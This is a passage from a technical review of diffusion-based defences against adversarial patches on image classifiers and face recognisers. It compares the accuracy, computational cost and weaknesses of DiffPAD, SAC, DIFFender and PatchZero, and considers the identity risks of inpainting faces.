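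1. The program shrinks the image and lets the diffusion model rebuild it at full size. Ordinary regions come back much as they were, while an adversarial pattern changes more because it is sensitive to the loss of resolution.
2. It measures how much each pixel has changed and counts those above a threshold $\tau$. This count is its estimate of the patch's area.
3. It slides a square window of that area over the image and stops where the window contains the most changed pixels, this time using a fixed threshold.
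4. It masks the square, and the diffusion model fills it in from the surrounding picture. This step is called inpainting.

The threshold depends on how much the whole image has changed:

$$\tau=\mu e+\nu,$$

where $e$ is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are fixed settings. Fu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the rebuilding error grows in proportion to the patch's area. An upper limit doesn't determine the actual error, so they also looked for the best threshold on sample images with patches of 3%, 5% and 7%, and found that it did rise roughly in a straight line with $e$.

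The square window is a serious restriction on faces, and Fu and colleagues say it may fail on adversarial glasses. Anna's frame has about 815 pixels spread over a width of 80. Even if the program estimated the frame's area perfectly, the window would be 29 pixels wide and would cover little more than a third of the frame, leaving the rest in the recogniser's input.

DiffPAD worked well on ImageNet photographs with square patches. A ConvNeXt classifier defended by DiffPAD had an accuracy of 82.3% on clean images and 82.2% to 82.3% under the two stronger attacks. With SAC, accuracy was 80.6% on clean images and 79.8% to 80.0% under the same attacks.

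Inpainting accounts for only part of that lead. When Fu and colleagues located the patch the same way but left the region masked, ConvNeXt scored 80.1% to 80.7%, so inpainting added about two points. With a Swin-V2 classifier, inpainting raised the score by 0.9 points under one attack and lowered it by 0.7 under the other.

DiffPAD also kept 88.3% to 90.0% accuracy in an adaptive test, but the attack computed gradients as if the defence returned the clean image. The attack did not try to mislead the step that locates the patch, which an informed attacker would probably target first.

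The face test is much smaller. Fu and colleagues attacked a VGG16 recogniser on the VGG Face collection with GDPA, which optimises both the position and the pattern of the patch. They switched to a diffusion model trained on faces, and show example images in which the recogniser again gives the right name with high confidence. They report no success rate, so the test does not show how often the method works on faces.

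DiffPAD requires a lot of computation because it runs the diffusion process twice per image, and each run needs many passes through a large network. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use in real time. They say DIFFender, an earlier method from Kang, Dong and colleagues, needs at least four runs. DIFFender finds the patch with a text-guided diffusion model, which requires either hand-written prompts or a procedure for tuning them.

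Yang and colleagues list DIFFender among their baselines, but their table of face results has no row for it. They report it on rendered three-dimensional objects, where it lowered clean accuracy from 88.17% to 80.20% and EoT still succeeded 55% of the time. With the enhanced PatchZero, clean accuracy was 88.00% and EoT succeeded 5% of the time. Adaptive attacks, however, succeeded more often against PatchZero (81%) than against DIFFender (45%). Hang Su co-authored both DIFFender and REIN-EAD, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor clean accuracy.

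### Invented detail and identity

Inpainting is riskier for faces than for most other pictures because face recognition has to identify a particular person, whereas a classifier can label a dog correctly if the filled-in part looks like any dog's. If a patch hides someone's eyes, a diffusion model can draw believable eyes, but it can only infer what that person's eyes look like from the rest of the face.

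Fu and colleagues ran their face example twice and got two different restorations. They present this as a strength because the recogniser identified the person correctly both times. But it only had to choose the best match from a fixed list, and the visible half of a face may be enough for that. In open-set recognition, where a match must also score above a threshold, inpainted eyes could push the score for two images of the same person below the threshold or, less often, raise a stranger's score above it.

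EAD's rendered faces give a rough indication of the danger. EG3D had access to the whole photograph, but its renderings still had an average similarity of only 0.58 to the original. Part of that loss comes from the change of camera angle, and DiffPAD does not change the uncovered skin, so its restorations should look more like the person.

Randomness also gives an attacker a new chance with each attempt. If one restoration in 500 makes an impostor pass, and attempts are independent, he has an 18% chance of getting in within 100 attempts. Capping the number of attempts would limit this risk, as it does for guessed passwords.

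Blanking is safer for a recogniser trained on faces with holes, because it can learn to ignore a black region but cannot distinguish inpainted eyes from real ones. Inpainting may still be better for a recogniser that handles holes badly and that the operator cannot retrain. To settle this, a tester would inpaint each face many times and compare every version with photographs of the wearer and of other people, at a strict threshold.

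### From rendering to print

None of the face tests in these three papers used a printed patch or a physical camera, and none tested a deployed recognition product. Rendering adds perspective to the digital tests but leaves out printer colours, glare and motion blur. EG3D also produces the small face image directly, so the patch never goes through face detection or alignment.

SAC's earlier test on printed patches used object detectors, and its segmenter had been retrained on photographs of such patches. The test therefore does not show whether a segmenter like RADAP's, which was trained on digital patches, would recognise a printed one.

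Researchers could test this fairly easily with video like that from Kaznacheev and colleagues' forehead-patch trial. They would run the segmenter on each frame, measure how much of the patch it marked, and compare the match scores before and after blanking. They would also need video of the same people walking past without the patch and with a plain rectangle in its place, to distinguish the effect of missed patches from that of a covered forehead.
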